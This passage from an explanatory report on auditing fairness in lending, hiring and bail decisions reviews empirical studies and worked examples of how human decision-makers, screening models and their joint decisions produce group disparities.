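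Lewis-Faupel and Tenev had no automated recommendations in their analysis, so they asked how strongly a missing factor would have to predict both denial and race to explain the 3.2 points. A factor that predicted both as well as credit score does, after accounting for the other recorded factors, would not be enough, but one twice as strong would be. They infer that credit scores, income and down payments contribute much of the disparity, and that other systemic barriers also contribute a large share.

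The two studies differ by less than a point on the size of the gap, and mainly disagree about what explains the gap that remains. Bhutta and colleagues restrict their sample to applications that went through the main automated systems, so they can use the systems' recommendation as a summary of many facts missing from the records. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev cover a wider market with fewer adjustments. Their test is useful for checking claims that a single unnamed factor explains the whole gap, but savings, job history and missing documents could together explain it, even though none is strong enough alone.

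Neither study can show whether lenders acted on accurate beliefs about risk. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev don't test for discrimination, and their data contain no repayment records. They cite a 2012 study by James Kau, Donald Keenan and Henry Munneke, in which borrowers in mostly Black neighbourhoods paid higher rates than their loan performance warranted. They take this as a sign that statistical discrimination alone can't explain racial disparities in mortgage lending. But the 2012 study compared interest rates across neighbourhoods, so it offers little evidence about why an underwriter refuses a particular applicant.

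Other researchers still find a large role for unequal treatment. In 2023, Marco Giacoletti and colleagues attributed at least half of a 7-point gap in denials to it, based on when in the month each group's loans closed. Bhutta and colleagues point out that the 7-point gap is not adjusted for credit score.

### Examiners paid to avoid early defaults

Repayment records are a poor guide to a mortgage lender's standards. The government often bears the loss on a default, and a borrower who refinances early can cost the lender money without missing a payment. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studies a simpler case, a British lender that recorded every payment on its small, high-interest loans. The average first loan was about £290 at an annual rate of 663%.

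The data cover 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 loan examiners between 2012 and 2014. Each branch assigned applicants to examiners in rotation and matched immigrants with examiners of the same ethnic background. Examiners could only approve or reject an application, since the firm set the loan's amount, interest rate and term. When each examiner is compared with others handling similar applicants, the share of applicants given loans is 36 percentage points higher for the most lenient examiner than for the strictest.

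Dobbie and colleagues used that variation to identify the borderline borrowers, by the method described earlier for repayment rates. Their outcome was profit, which they measured as everything a borrower paid on the first loan and any later ones, minus everything the firm lent that borrower.

| | Borderline profit per borrower | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Native-born applicants | £197 | |
| Immigrants | £767 | £570 |
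| Younger applicants | £340 | |
| Older applicants | £688 | £348 |

The firm was turning away immigrants and older people who would have been more profitable than others it accepted. The estimates of these profit gaps are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about £230 to £910 for immigrants and £30 to £670 for older applicants. There was no sign of a gap between women and men. Comparing average profits would have put the immigrant gap at only £102 and wrongly suggested a bias against women.

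Both prejudice and the way examiners were paid could explain their decisions. Examiners earned a bonus for each loan they made and lost some of it if the borrower defaulted in the first few months. The firm, however, made most of its money over the next year or two, as borrowers topped up their loans and took out new ones. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to default early than other applicants who were equally profitable in the long run. An examiner who cared only about her bonus would therefore refuse too many of them, even if she wasn't prejudiced.

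Two results support this account. The examiners showed no significant bias when judged by early default, the outcome used in their contracts. They were also good at avoiding defaults but bad at choosing profitable borrowers. The second most lenient fifth of examiners refused 8.5 percentage points more of their applicants than the most lenient fifth. These extra refusals cut the default rate by 2.3 percentage points but cut profit by £29 per applicant, a worse result than refusing people at random. An algorithm trained to predict long-run profit would have raised it by £38 with the same number of refusals, or by £33 if it did not use nationality, age or sex.

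The first of these results is weaker than the second. Among borderline applicants, the default rate was 14 percentage points lower for older applicants than for younger ones, with a 95% interval from 35 points lower to 6 points higher. That range is so wide that a double standard on default could easily go undetected.

The result of an audit depends on the outcome the auditor chooses. The examiners pass if they are judged on preventing early defaults but fail if they are judged on earning long-run profits. A model trained on early defaults would be no better, since it would learn to refuse the same people. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that a model trained on long-run profit would eliminate the bias and earn the firm over 21% more per applicant.

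Bias here is measured as a loss to the lender, and the refused applicants may not have lost as much. More than a third of first loans ended in default, and the annual rate was 663%, so some people may have been better off without a loan.

### Prices online and in person

A lender can also approve everyone equally but charge some borrowers more. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, looked for this in mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought or the FHA insured. Lenders bear little of the default risk on these loans, so creditworthiness shouldn't explain much of what they charge beyond the guarantor's fees. Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers of equal risk, which cost them over $450 million a year in total.

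Online lending didn't consistently narrow the rate gap. On loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap at financial technology (fintech) firms was similar to that at other lenders, but it was smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Such a gap can arise without animus. An algorithm could, for instance, learn to charge more to people who are unlikely to look for a better offer.

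The evidence on approvals conflicts. In an earlier version of their study, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) concluded that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approving loans. But Bhutta and colleagues, who had credit scores for every applicant, found that in 2018 and 2019 the unexplained gap between Black and white applicants was 1.9 points wider at fintech lenders than elsewhere. Part of that difference reflects the kinds of loans fintech lenders make. On ordinary home-purchase loans, the gap was 2.3 points at fintech lenders and about 1.5 at others, and fintech lenders denied more people in general. In both comparisons, the gap was no smaller at fintech lenders, even though their applicants have less contact with staff.

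Researchers also dispute the size of the price gap. A borrower can pay the lender an upfront fee, known as points, to get a lower interest rate. In *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*, Hollier (2020) reported on Federal Reserve economists who found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points higher but also paid fewer points, which made up the difference. An auditor who compares only interest rates would mistake that choice for discrimination. But Lewis-Faupel and Tenev cite work by David Hao Zhang and Paul Willen, who argue that lenders offered some groups worse combinations of rates and points to choose from.

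In the 2018–2019 records, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps of 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 basis points for Hispanic borrowers, along with slightly higher fees. This amounts to a dollar or two a month for one household.

Much larger differences arise after the loan is made. *Mortgage Prepayment, Race, and Monetary Policy* (Gerardi, Willen and Zhang, 2023) found that Black and Hispanic borrowers with existing loans were paying over 50 basis points more than white borrowers, mainly because white borrowers were more likely to refinance or move when rates fell. The gap would have been large even if everyone had started at the same rate. An audit of the original lending decision, whether made by a person or a program, would miss the differences that arise later.

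### Who gains from a better default model?

A more accurate model can widen or narrow the gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a simple model gives everyone with a short credit history a 65% chance of repaying, and the lender requires 75%, so it refuses them all. A better model separates these applicants into some with a 90% chance and others with a 50% chance. If half of group 1's applicants are in the safer set but only a quarter of group 2's, the lender now approves 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 2. Both groups get more loans, but the gap between them grows from zero to 25 points. The gap can instead narrow if the simple model had been underrating group 2's safest applicants.

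Using US mortgage data, Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022) that more sophisticated models could slightly reduce disparities in denials. But Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from them, and differences in interest rates between groups grew. A bank that upgrades its model therefore has to audit approvals and prices separately.

### Which differences should an auditor adjust for?

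Nearly every disagreement in this literature involves the choice of risk factors. The gap between Black and white applicants in the full mortgage records, including applications that didn't go through one of the main automated systems, shows how much depends on it:

| Factors adjusted for | Extra denials of Black applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 points |
| Income, loan amount, co-applicant, county and month | 8.4 points |
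| The above and credit score | 5.0 points |
| The above, loan-to-value ratio and debt-to-income ratio | 3.2 points |
| The above and lender | 2.7 points |

Before 2018, the mortgage records had enough data for only the first two rows. An auditor who stopped there would have blamed lenders for refusals that reflected real differences in credit history, which is the reason to adjust for credit score.

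The case against adjusting for credit score is that the score itself can be unfair. Suppose two people are each 90% likely to repay. One has used credit cards for years and scores 720. The other has paid his rent on time for just as long, but his credit file doesn't record it and he scores 660. A lender with a cutoff of 680 refuses only the second. If people like him are more common in group 2, the lender will refuse more of that group's reliable borrowers. Yet an auditor who adjusts for credit score will find no gap between the groups, because everyone who scored 660 got the same answer. The example is realistic, since Fannie Mae's automated system took no account of rent payments in 2018 and 2019, though it has since begun to.

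Which factors an auditor should adjust for depends on her question. To find out whether an underwriter treated two identical files differently, she should adjust for everything in the file, including a flawed score, because the underwriter didn't create the flaw. To find out whether the bank's lending is fair to people who would repay, she has to justify each factor separately. Bhutta and colleagues address only the first question, and acknowledge that past discrimination, in employment for example, may have lowered the scores they adjust for.

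Some adjustments can hide the lender's own conduct. If an underwriter overlooks part of an applicant's income, the recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high, and the auditor then adjusts for that inflated ratio. Bhutta and colleagues checked for this by comparing the incomes borrowers reported with those lenders had recorded, and found no sign that lenders understated minority incomes more often. But they could check only people who got a loan, and the problem would be worst among applicants who didn't.

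Adjusting for the lender raises a similar difficulty. In the analysis by Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, Hispanic borrowers paid 9.6 basis points more than white borrowers with the same credit score and ratios, but only 2.0 more when both used the same lender. Most of the gap came from Hispanic borrowers using more expensive lenders. Each lender could therefore pass its own audit even though Hispanic borrowers paid more across the market.

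An auditor could avoid choosing among risk factors by comparing only applicants who would have repaid. Arnold and colleagues made a similar comparison among defendants in New York bail cases. Mortgage lenders deny only about 10% of applications, so fewer outcomes are missing than in the bail cases. But borrowers choose their lenders, so the auditor couldn't treat lenders like randomly assigned judges. The auditor would instead need to find a lender that assigned files to underwriters at random, and to know which underwriter handled each file.

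Where that isn't possible, she can report the gap at each stage of adjustment and ask the lender to justify the factors that shrink it most. A model's developer can test whether a factor improves the model's predictions of default, and a lender can run the same test on a rule it gives its underwriters. Bhutta and colleagues see a possible disparate impact in the rules that lenders add to the automated systems' requirements. Those added rules may not be entirely justified when the government carries most of the risk.

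## What do hiring records show about recruiters and screening models?

Employers have no agreed definition of a good hire. It might be someone who passes the interviews, accepts the offer, stays for a year or earns a high rating, and a recruiter who does well by one of these measures may do badly by another. Auditors of mortgage lending, by contrast, broadly agree on what a good loan is, although they argue about which risk factors to adjust for.

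An auditor will have the measure she picks for very few people. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large US company. The company interviewed 5.4% of the applicants, made offers to 1.1% and hired 0.6%. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 people who applied in the first two years have a performance rating on file. By comparison, New York's judges released 73% of defendants.

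Each stage also has its own decision-maker, and the outcome of one stage is the decision made at the next. At this company, recruiters read the applications, employees interviewed candidates, a hiring team voted on offers, and the candidate said yes or no. If the interviewers judge women too harshly, the company will hire fewer of the women the recruiters picked. An auditor who judges the recruiters by how many of their picks are hired may then conclude that the recruiters were too generous to women.

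The decision-makers may also have different aims. Cowgill and Perkowski (2024), in *Delegation in Hiring*, studied outside recruiters, who have to find candidates the employer wants and predict who would accept an offer. A recruiter might therefore pass over a strong candidate she expects to take another job.

### When every stage passes and the whole fails

Suppose a résumé model, an interviewer and a manager each pass or reject 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The auditor divides group 2's pass rate by group 1's at each stage and compares the result with the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

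| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Pass the résumé screen | 500 (50%) | 420 (42%) | 0.84 |
| Pass the interview | 200 (40%) | 147 (35%) | 0.88 |
| Get an offer | 100 (50%) | 63 (43%) | 0.86 |
| Whole process | 10% | 6.3% | 0.63 |

All three decision-makers pass, yet group 2's applicants get offers only 63% as often as group 1's. The ratios multiply:

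ratio for the whole process = 0.84 × 0.875 × 0.857 = 0.63

If three stages each had a ratio of exactly 0.8, the overall ratio would be 0.51. Guaranteeing 0.8 overall would require a ratio of about 0.93 at each stage. The supplier of the résumé model may have figures only for its own stage, so the employer has to multiply the ratios.

Checking only the final ratio can miss unfairness at earlier stages. A manager who favours group 2 could bring the total back to parity without helping the people whom the résumé model wrongly rejected. Equal pass rates at a late stage can also be misleading. If the résumé screen demands more of group 2, the members who get through will tend to be stronger, so a fair interviewer should pass a larger share of them. An interviewer who passes equal shares of both groups may also be holding group 2 to a higher standard.

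The company that Li and colleagues studied had a pipeline of this kind, though its first stage alone would have failed the check. In 2018 and early 2019, its recruiters interviewed Black and Hispanic applicants at about 68% of the rate for everyone else. Over the whole period, these applicants were 13% of the pool and under 5% of hires, so they were at most about 36% as likely as other applicants to be hired. Some of the drop after the first stage may come from candidates who turned down offers.

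### Better hires, fewer minority interviews

Li and colleagues then asked whom two models would have interviewed in the same period, given the same number of places. The conventional model learned from past interviews which applicants the company went on to hire, and picked those with the highest predicted chance. The other model also valued learning about unfamiliar applicants:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

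Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 17% with an uncertainty of 5, because the company has rarely interviewed anyone like her. The conventional model ranks the first applicant higher. The exploration model scores them at 23.9 and 26.8, so it ranks the second higher. Interviewing her would also make the model's next predictions more reliable.

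| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Their interview rate relative to other applicants' | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 0.68 | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 0.29 | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploration model | 24.3% | 2.09 | 27% (estimate) |

The conventional model did best on the quality of those selected but worst on selection rates. The exploration model improved on the recruiters' hiring rate and would have selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews, but it also failed statistical parity because it would have selected other applicants less than half as often. The result also depends on the protected attribute. Women received 34% of the recruiters' interviews, but would have received 41% under the conventional model and 38% under the exploration model.

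Both models received each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex as inputs. When the researchers withheld these from the exploration model, the Black and Hispanic share of applicants selected for interviews fell to about 14%, close to their share of all applicants, and the estimated hiring rate dropped only slightly. But white applicants would have got interviews only about 73% as often as Asian applicants, a gap an auditor would miss by comparing Black and Hispanic applicants with everyone else.

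### How good is the evidence on quality?

The hiring rates for the models are estimates because the company never interviewed most of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues approached this problem, known as selective labels, in three ways.

The first comparison covered only applicants whom the company interviewed. They were ranked once by the exploration model's score and once by how likely recruiters were to pick someone with that file. The company hired 16.6% of the applicants who were in the top half of only the model ranking, and 6.3% of those who were in the top half of only the recruiter ranking.

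They then weighted the interviewed applicants to resemble the models' picks, which produced the estimates of 27% and 32%. Weighting can fail when decision-makers have private information, but this is less of a worry here than with underwriters, because these recruiters never met the applicants and worked from a standardised online form.

The third approach compared lenient recruiters with strict ones. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and a recruiter three-quarters of the way up the leniency scale passed 50% more applicants than one a quarter of the way up. If recruiters ranked applicants well, the company would have hired a smaller share of the applicants lenient recruiters passed. It didn't, which suggests that the recruiters had little useful private information or little skill at ranking.

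Li and colleagues also examined borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those with high exploration scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. The researchers present this as further support for the model, but the standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 points, so the 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for better quality therefore comes mainly from the other two approaches.

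In all three, an applicant counts as good if the company chose to hire them and they accepted. If the hiring team was biased, the models learned to favour the applicants that team preferred. The performance ratings cover only 180 employees, but they give no sign that recruiters were giving up quick hires to get better workers. The employees whom recruiters would have favoured were less likely to earn the top rating.

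### Letting a model overrule the recruiters

A randomised experiment avoids most of this estimation. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports one at a large company hiring software engineers. An algorithm scored about 40,000 applications and flagged the roughly 800 with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. The experiment randomly sent some flagged applicants straight to interview and left the others for a recruiter to screen. Neither the recruiters nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

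As with borderline borrowers, dividing the extra offers by the extra interviews gives the success rate of applicants whom only the algorithm would have chosen. They were 14% more likely to get an offer than applicants whom both the algorithm and the recruiters would have chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Cowgill also reports that the algorithm increased hiring of women, racial minorities and people without referrals, prior experience or a degree from an elite college.

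This is surprising, since the algorithm had learned from the company's past offers and counted everyone the recruiters had turned away as a failure. Cowgill attributes the result to the recruiters' inconsistency. They sometimes let through applicants of a kind they usually rejected, and the algorithm could learn from how those applicants did. If the recruiters had rejected such applicants every time, it would have had nothing to learn from. So the inconsistency that makes a person hard to audit can help a model trained on her decisions avoid her bias. Cowgill allows, however, that bias by race or sex could be too consistent for an algorithm to unlearn.

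That might be why the conventional model in the study by Li and colleagues selected so few Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. Another possible reason is that their model took race as an input, while algorithms of the kind Cowgill tested generally exclude demographic data. Each study covered only one company, so there is no way to tell.

An algorithm may deduct points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants, if recruiters would have penalised them more. In the experiment, Cowgill found that the algorithm's weights were often opposite in direction to its effect on who got through. An auditor who wants to know whom a model helps or harms therefore can't rely on its decision rule alone, and has to compare its choices with those of the people it replaces.

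### A comparison that favours recruiters

Kaya and Bogers (2026) reached a different result in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of recruiting at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a text-matching model has first shown them a list of suggested candidates, which they can use or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025.

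Its fairness measure compares how often qualified women and men are selected, a version of statistical parity that adjusts for qualifications. By this measure, recruiters who searched on their own produced fairer lists than the model did. Recruiters who looked at the model's suggestions before searching produced even fairer lists.

However, recruiters chose when to skip the model's suggestions, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so the vacancies were not split at random. The figures for recruiters alone cover only the vacancies where they skipped the suggestions, while the model's figures cover all vacancies. If women and men are easier to match in some industries than in others, part of the difference between the figures could come from the mix of jobs. Comparing the model's lists with the recruiters' on only the vacancies where they skipped the suggestions would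 remove that problem.

The recruiters also worked without seeing names, photographs, ages or sex. Their good result may therefore reflect Jobindex's search page as much as human judgement, and it isn't comparable with the callback gaps from fictitious applications, where employers saw a name.

Quality is harder to judge here, because Jobindex doesn't learn whom its clients hire. It knows only how the people it contacted responded: 15% positively, 14% negatively and 71% not at all. The model learned from this feedback, so it predicted interest in a job more than ability to do it. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that behavioural records like these mix up what people were shown, what they wanted and what they were qualified for.

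### Do applicants feel fairly treated?

Language models now conduct interviews as well. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the recruiters' question guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a test score, then decided whether to make an offer.

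| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Survey respondents reporting sex discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

The AI interviewer does better in the middle rows, which cover quality. In a revision of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. They attribute the gains to the AI interviewer's consistency, since human recruiters varied more in what they asked.

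The only clear fairness result, in the last row, concerns what applicants reported, and it is fragile. Only 14% of the applicants invited to take the survey completed it, and the percentages rest on 22 reports of discrimination about human interviewers and 62 about the AI. (The published totals of 346 and 1,818 respondents give slightly different percentages, but the figures match if those totals leave out the people who reported discrimination.) The difference has a p-value of 0.02, which would not be statistically significant after correcting for the survey's roughly a dozen questions. The two groups gave similar ratings when asked how fair the interview was overall.

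An applicant may also fail to notice discrimination, or suspect it where there was none. To find out whether the AI interviewer changed how women fared, an auditor would compare the gap between women's and men's offer rates under each kind of interviewer. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, and both groups are large, with women making up 60% of applicants.

The test would be much harder to interpret at a firm that let every applicant choose between an AI and a human interviewer. When Jabarian and Henkel offered applicants that choice, 78% picked the AI, and these applicants scored lower on the language and analytical tests than those who picked a person. If one group of applicants chose the AI more often, comparing outcomes by interviewer would mix the interviewer's effect with differences between the applicants who chose each one.

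### Applicants who leave, and applicants who can be followed

Applicants also decide whether to continue at each stage of hiring. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers advertised four real jobs, received 4,323 applications and invited every applicant to an AI-led interview, but only 1,108 completed it. When three-quarters of applicants drop out at one stage, a large gap between groups can appear even if nobody is rejected. An auditor who starts counting at the completed interviews will miss that gap.

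In a field experiment, Avery and colleagues (2024) found that the gap between women's and men's application completion rates narrowed when applicants knew that AI would assess them. Their survey suggests that women expected less bias from AI. Selection rates calculated from completed applications miss this effect because they exclude women who gave up. An employer could have equal selection rates for women and men partly because its reputation had driven away all but the most confident women.

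Auditors can fill a different gap in hiring records by following applicants after they leave the process. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026) reports a field experiment in which recruiters and an AI tool both assessed interviews, and researchers then tracked how the applicants fared in the job market. The tool predicted who would later find work substantially better than the recruiters did. This outcome doesn't depend on whether the original employer hired the applicant, so it avoids the usual problem of selective labels. But it reflects other employers' decisions, so if those employers favor men, a tool that also favors men will look more accurate. The auditor will need some measure of how well people do the job to tell skill from shared prejudice.

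## What should be audited when a person decides with a model's advice?

The firm that tried out an AI interviewer still had a recruiter make every offer. Such arrangements are common. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. An audit of the model alone, or of the recruiter working alone, doesn't cover this case, because the recruiter now sees the model's output before deciding:

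D = f(X, A, U, M, ε)

M is the model's advice, and the other terms are the file, the group, private information and noise, as before. The advice can pass every fairness test while the decisions fail, because a person may treat the same advice differently for different groups. The person may also correct bad advice. An auditor has to test the final decision, because that is what affects applicants. The auditor also needs the advice that preceded it to tell whether the model or the person needs fixing.

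### Hiding the group from the model

Keeping the protected attribute out of a model is a common precaution. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, describe a case in which it backfires. They compare a group-blind model, which predicts the average past outcome for everyone with the same file, with a group-aware model, which gives each group's average separately. Their decision-maker is biased in a particular way:

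- She wants accurate estimates and has no animus.
- She believes that the gap between groups, among people with the same file, is δ, when the true gap is a smaller number, γ.
- She revises her beliefs in light of evidence, as Bayes' rule prescribes, but sees only the prediction for the case in front of her.

Suppose 75% of group 1 and 71% of group 2 repay among applicants with identical files, but an underwriter believes the figures are 85% and 65%. A group-blind model predicts 73% for all of them. She can learn from this that her overall average was slightly too high, but she learns nothing about the difference between the groups, so her estimates stay 20 points apart. A group-aware model predicts 75% and 71%. If she gives the advice and her own belief equal weight, her estimates become 80% and 68%.

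| Gap between the groups' estimates | Model alone | Underwriter with the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind model | 0 points | 20 points |
| Group-aware model | 4 points | 12 points |

Removing the group from the model narrows the gap if the model decides and widens it if the underwriter does. With group-aware advice,

gap = w × γ + (1 − w) × δ

where w is the weight she gives the advice. It rises with the amount of data behind the prediction and with how unsure she was to begin with. Given enough data, group-aware advice also makes her more accurate, so the bank doesn't have to trade accuracy for a smaller gap. Gillis and colleagues expect the same problem when a developer removes close proxies for the group, such as a postcode.

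The result holds only if the bias is a mistaken belief that evidence can change. An underwriter with a taste for discrimination would keep her double standard whatever the model predicted, and if the training data were biased, group-aware advice could confirm her prejudice. Such advice could also lead her to treat people with identical files differently, which may be disparate treatment. A bank can't determine the effect of group-aware advice by inspecting the model alone, because the effect depends on the people using it.

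The researchers tried the idea on 1,241 online participants, who guessed how well people had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with the average score of a comparison group. The researchers randomised whether that group included both sexes or only the test-taker's own. Women had scored higher on the test. Participants who saw combined averages guessed that men had done better, while those who saw separate averages guessed that the sexes had done about equally well.

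These results, which the researchers call preliminary, reflect the actual mix of test-takers. Among men and women of similar age and education, participants given combined averages rated the sexes about equally, while those given separate averages rated women higher. The higher ratings for women were closer to the truth, but an auditor who wanted equal ratings would say the advice had made things worse. The participants' mistake also differed from the one in the model. They misjudged how education related to women's scores more than they underrated women compared with similar men.

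### More accurate advice, same prejudice

A model can also increase discrimination by becoming more accurate, even if its errors are unrelated to group. *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) assumes that two groups have the same distribution of default risk and that a model predicts each applicant's risk with some random error. A human evaluator adds a penalty to the predictions for one group and refuses anyone whose total exceeds a cutoff.

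Suppose the cutoff is 50% and the penalty for group 2 is 10 points, so group 2's applicants need a predicted risk below 40%. For an applicant whose true risk is y, discrimination is the difference that group membership makes to the chance of approval:

Φ((0.5 − y) / σ) − Φ((0.4 − y) / σ)

Here σ is the typical size of the model's error, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

| Applicant's true risk | Discrimination when σ is 20 points | Discrimination when σ is 5 points |
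|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20 points | 68 points |
| 30% | 15 points | 2 points |

With perfect predictions, an applicant from group 2 with a true risk of 45% would always be refused a loan because of the penalty. A noisy model sometimes underestimates her risk by enough for her to get one, which Khan calls being "saved by randomness". The better model removes that chance, but it also protects the applicant with a 30% risk, whose risk the noisy model sometimes overestimated by enough for the penalty to affect the decision.

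The better model can therefore raise or lower total discrimination. If half of applicants have a 45% risk and half a 30% risk, it raises average discrimination from 17 to 35 points. If only a tenth have a 45% risk, it lowers the average from 15 to 9 points.

Khan assumes that the penalty stays the same when the model improves, whereas the decision-maker in the model by Gillis and colleagues learns from what she sees. Khan's assumption is more plausible in the short run, since a bank may upgrade its model without telling the underwriters how much better it is, and they get little feedback. If discrimination rises after an upgrade, the bank may blame the new model and spend money removing a bias that isn't there, when limiting the underwriters' discretion would do more good.

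### People who follow biased advice

Human review is supposed to catch a model's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 online participants in *No Thoughts Just AI*. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified. The researchers analyzed 1,526 trials after discarding those in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate and early ones affected by an error in how often candidates were recommended.

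Each participant chose once without advice and then three times with recommendations that the researchers had made up but presented as coming from an AI system. Moderately biased advice favoured one group about three-quarters of the time, a rate based on how often three real language models had favoured white candidates. Severely biased advice recommended candidates from only one group. Choosing three of the four qualified candidates meant taking both from one group and one from the other, so the researchers measured how often participants took both white candidates.

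| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommends only the other group | 9% | 14% |

With moderately biased advice, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the advice. They resisted severe bias only slightly. For high-status jobs, the 90% figure means that participants selected about 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the others. The advice swayed even participants who called it poor. When the advice recommended only the other group for high-status jobs, they chose both white candidates about 45 percentage points less often than without advice.

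This is strong evidence that people use biased advice to break ties, but weaker evidence of how recruiters behave. The candidates were equally qualified, so following the advice never meant choosing a worse one, and the participants had no job at stake. The trial without advice always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison, though neither would explain why choices shifted in whichever direction the advice was biased.

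An auditor who examined only overrides would find little wrong in this experiment, because the bias came from decisions in which people agreed with the model. A low override rate is therefore not evidence that human review is working.

### Judges who overrule the advice

Judges are less likely to follow a model's advice. In a 2020 survey by Monahan and colleagues that Khan cites, about 5% of Virginia's criminal judges said they relied mainly on risk scores, 38% only on their own judgement, and 54% equally on both.

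Advice can change judges' decisions even when they are free to ignore it. Before June 2011, court officers in Kentucky could tell a judge by phone whether a defendant's risk score was low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended release without money bail for low and moderate scores. A judge could overrule the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk". Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation. The share released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%.

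The risk scores hadn't changed, and by Albright's estimate judges were already using them in about 80% of cases, so most of the increase came from the recommendation itself. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges, because a judge who followed it could share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. An auditor should record exactly what the decision-maker saw, because the same score can have different effects with and without a recommended action.

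In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, white and Black defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to get it.

Most of this difference arose between judges. When Albright's analysis let the law's effect vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation for defendants of any race. Auditing each judge separately would miss most of the disparity the policy created across the state.

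Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied risk scores in Virginia's felony sentencing. Judges responded to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests they had aims besides preventing crime. The researchers detected no improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration. Albright reports that Stevenson and Doleac, too, found judges more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score.

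Their earlier brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) shows how far practice can depart from a policy on paper. Following Kentucky's recommendations in every case would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points. It actually rose by four, from 63% to 67%. (Bail decisions changed more than releases did, perhaps because many defendants had already been getting out by paying.)

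Overrides can also do good. Gillis and colleagues cite a trial by Grimon and Mills in which social workers who received an algorithm's advice paid more attention to facts the algorithm didn't use, and fewer children were hospitalized. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat every departure from the advice as an error.

### Auditing the joint decision

For each case, an institution should keep four records:

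1. The person's own view before seeing any advice.
2. The advice as she saw it, including any score or label.
3. The final decision.
4. Any override, with her reason.

The auditor then compares each by group. Call it an upward override when the person approves someone the model advised against, and a downward override when she refuses someone it recommended. Counting each as a share of all the group's applicants,

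final gap = gap in advice + gap in upward overrides − gap in downward overrides

If Kentucky judges had always followed the recommendation, lenient bail would have been 3.3 percentage points less common for Black defendants, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so judges' departures from the recommendation account for the other 6.

Auditors also need the person's first view. Each of the three invented banks below has 100 applicants in each group, and final approval rates of 60% for group 1 and 50% for group 2. Each cell gives the figure for group 1, then group 2.

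| | Biased model | Biased underwriter | Selective overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter's first view is yes | 60, 60 | 60, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Model advises yes | 60, 50 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Downward overrides | 0, 0 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Final approvals | 60, 50 | 60, 50 | 60, 50 |

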